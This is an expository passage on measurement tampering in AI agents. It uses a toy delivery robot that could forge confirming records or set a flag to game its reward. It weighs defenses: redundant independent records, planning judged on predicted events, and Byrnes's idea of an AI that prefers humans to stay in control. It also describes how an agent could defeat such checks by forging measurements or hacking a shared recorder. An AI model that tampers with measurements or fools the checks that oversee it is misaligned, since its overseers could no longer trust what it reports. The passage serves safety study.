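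One defense is to keep many records. The reader who brought up the logbook argued that the world is full of records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently. Suppose five independent records have to confirm the order, and the robot has a 10% chance of forging each one. Its chance of forging all five is 1 in 100,000. But if each record misses 2% of genuine orders, the office turns away almost 10% of honest deliveries. Requiring only three of the five nearly eliminates these mistakes but raises the robot's chance of cheating successfully to about 0.9%.

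These figures hold only if the records are independent. If all five cameras send their pictures to one computer, the robot only has to break into that computer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies a related setting, where the best available guess is that the intended result occurred if every measurement is positive. An agent that can fake all the measurements can make this guess wrong.

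A planner can judge each plan by its predicted events. It simulates the plan and applies the update rule δ to the predicted cells, ignoring what the flag would show. The robot then no longer gains anything by pressing the switch. The plan "right, set the flag, right" fails because the robot never enters the desk, and the six-step plan passes.

Byrnes's proposal to give an AI a preference for people remaining in control works this way, because the AI scores the whole course of events in each plan. A plan to remove that preference from its own program would score badly too. The reader replied that a good planner would look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises control. Byrnes answered that an activist who wants to save the rainforest would refuse a machine that merely made them believe they had saved it. This fairly describes an agent that already cares about the right thing, but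 it doesn't show how to train one. Byrnes also thinks it is an open problem how the AI should handle situations in which its idea of control breaks down. Metoyer's agents also show that a trial-and-error learner may never reach the point of comparing plans.

Of the three remedies, only judging plans by predicted events removes the motive for tampering rather than the opportunity. But it can't protect the robot from other people's forgeries, because the simulation has to start from what the robot believes about the past. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the flag is already set. It can go straight to the office in two steps, or visit the desk first and arrive in six. Suppose also that each step of delay reduces the delivery's value by 1%. Visiting the desk is then worthwhile if the robot is less than 0.99⁴, or about 96%, sure that the flag is genuine.
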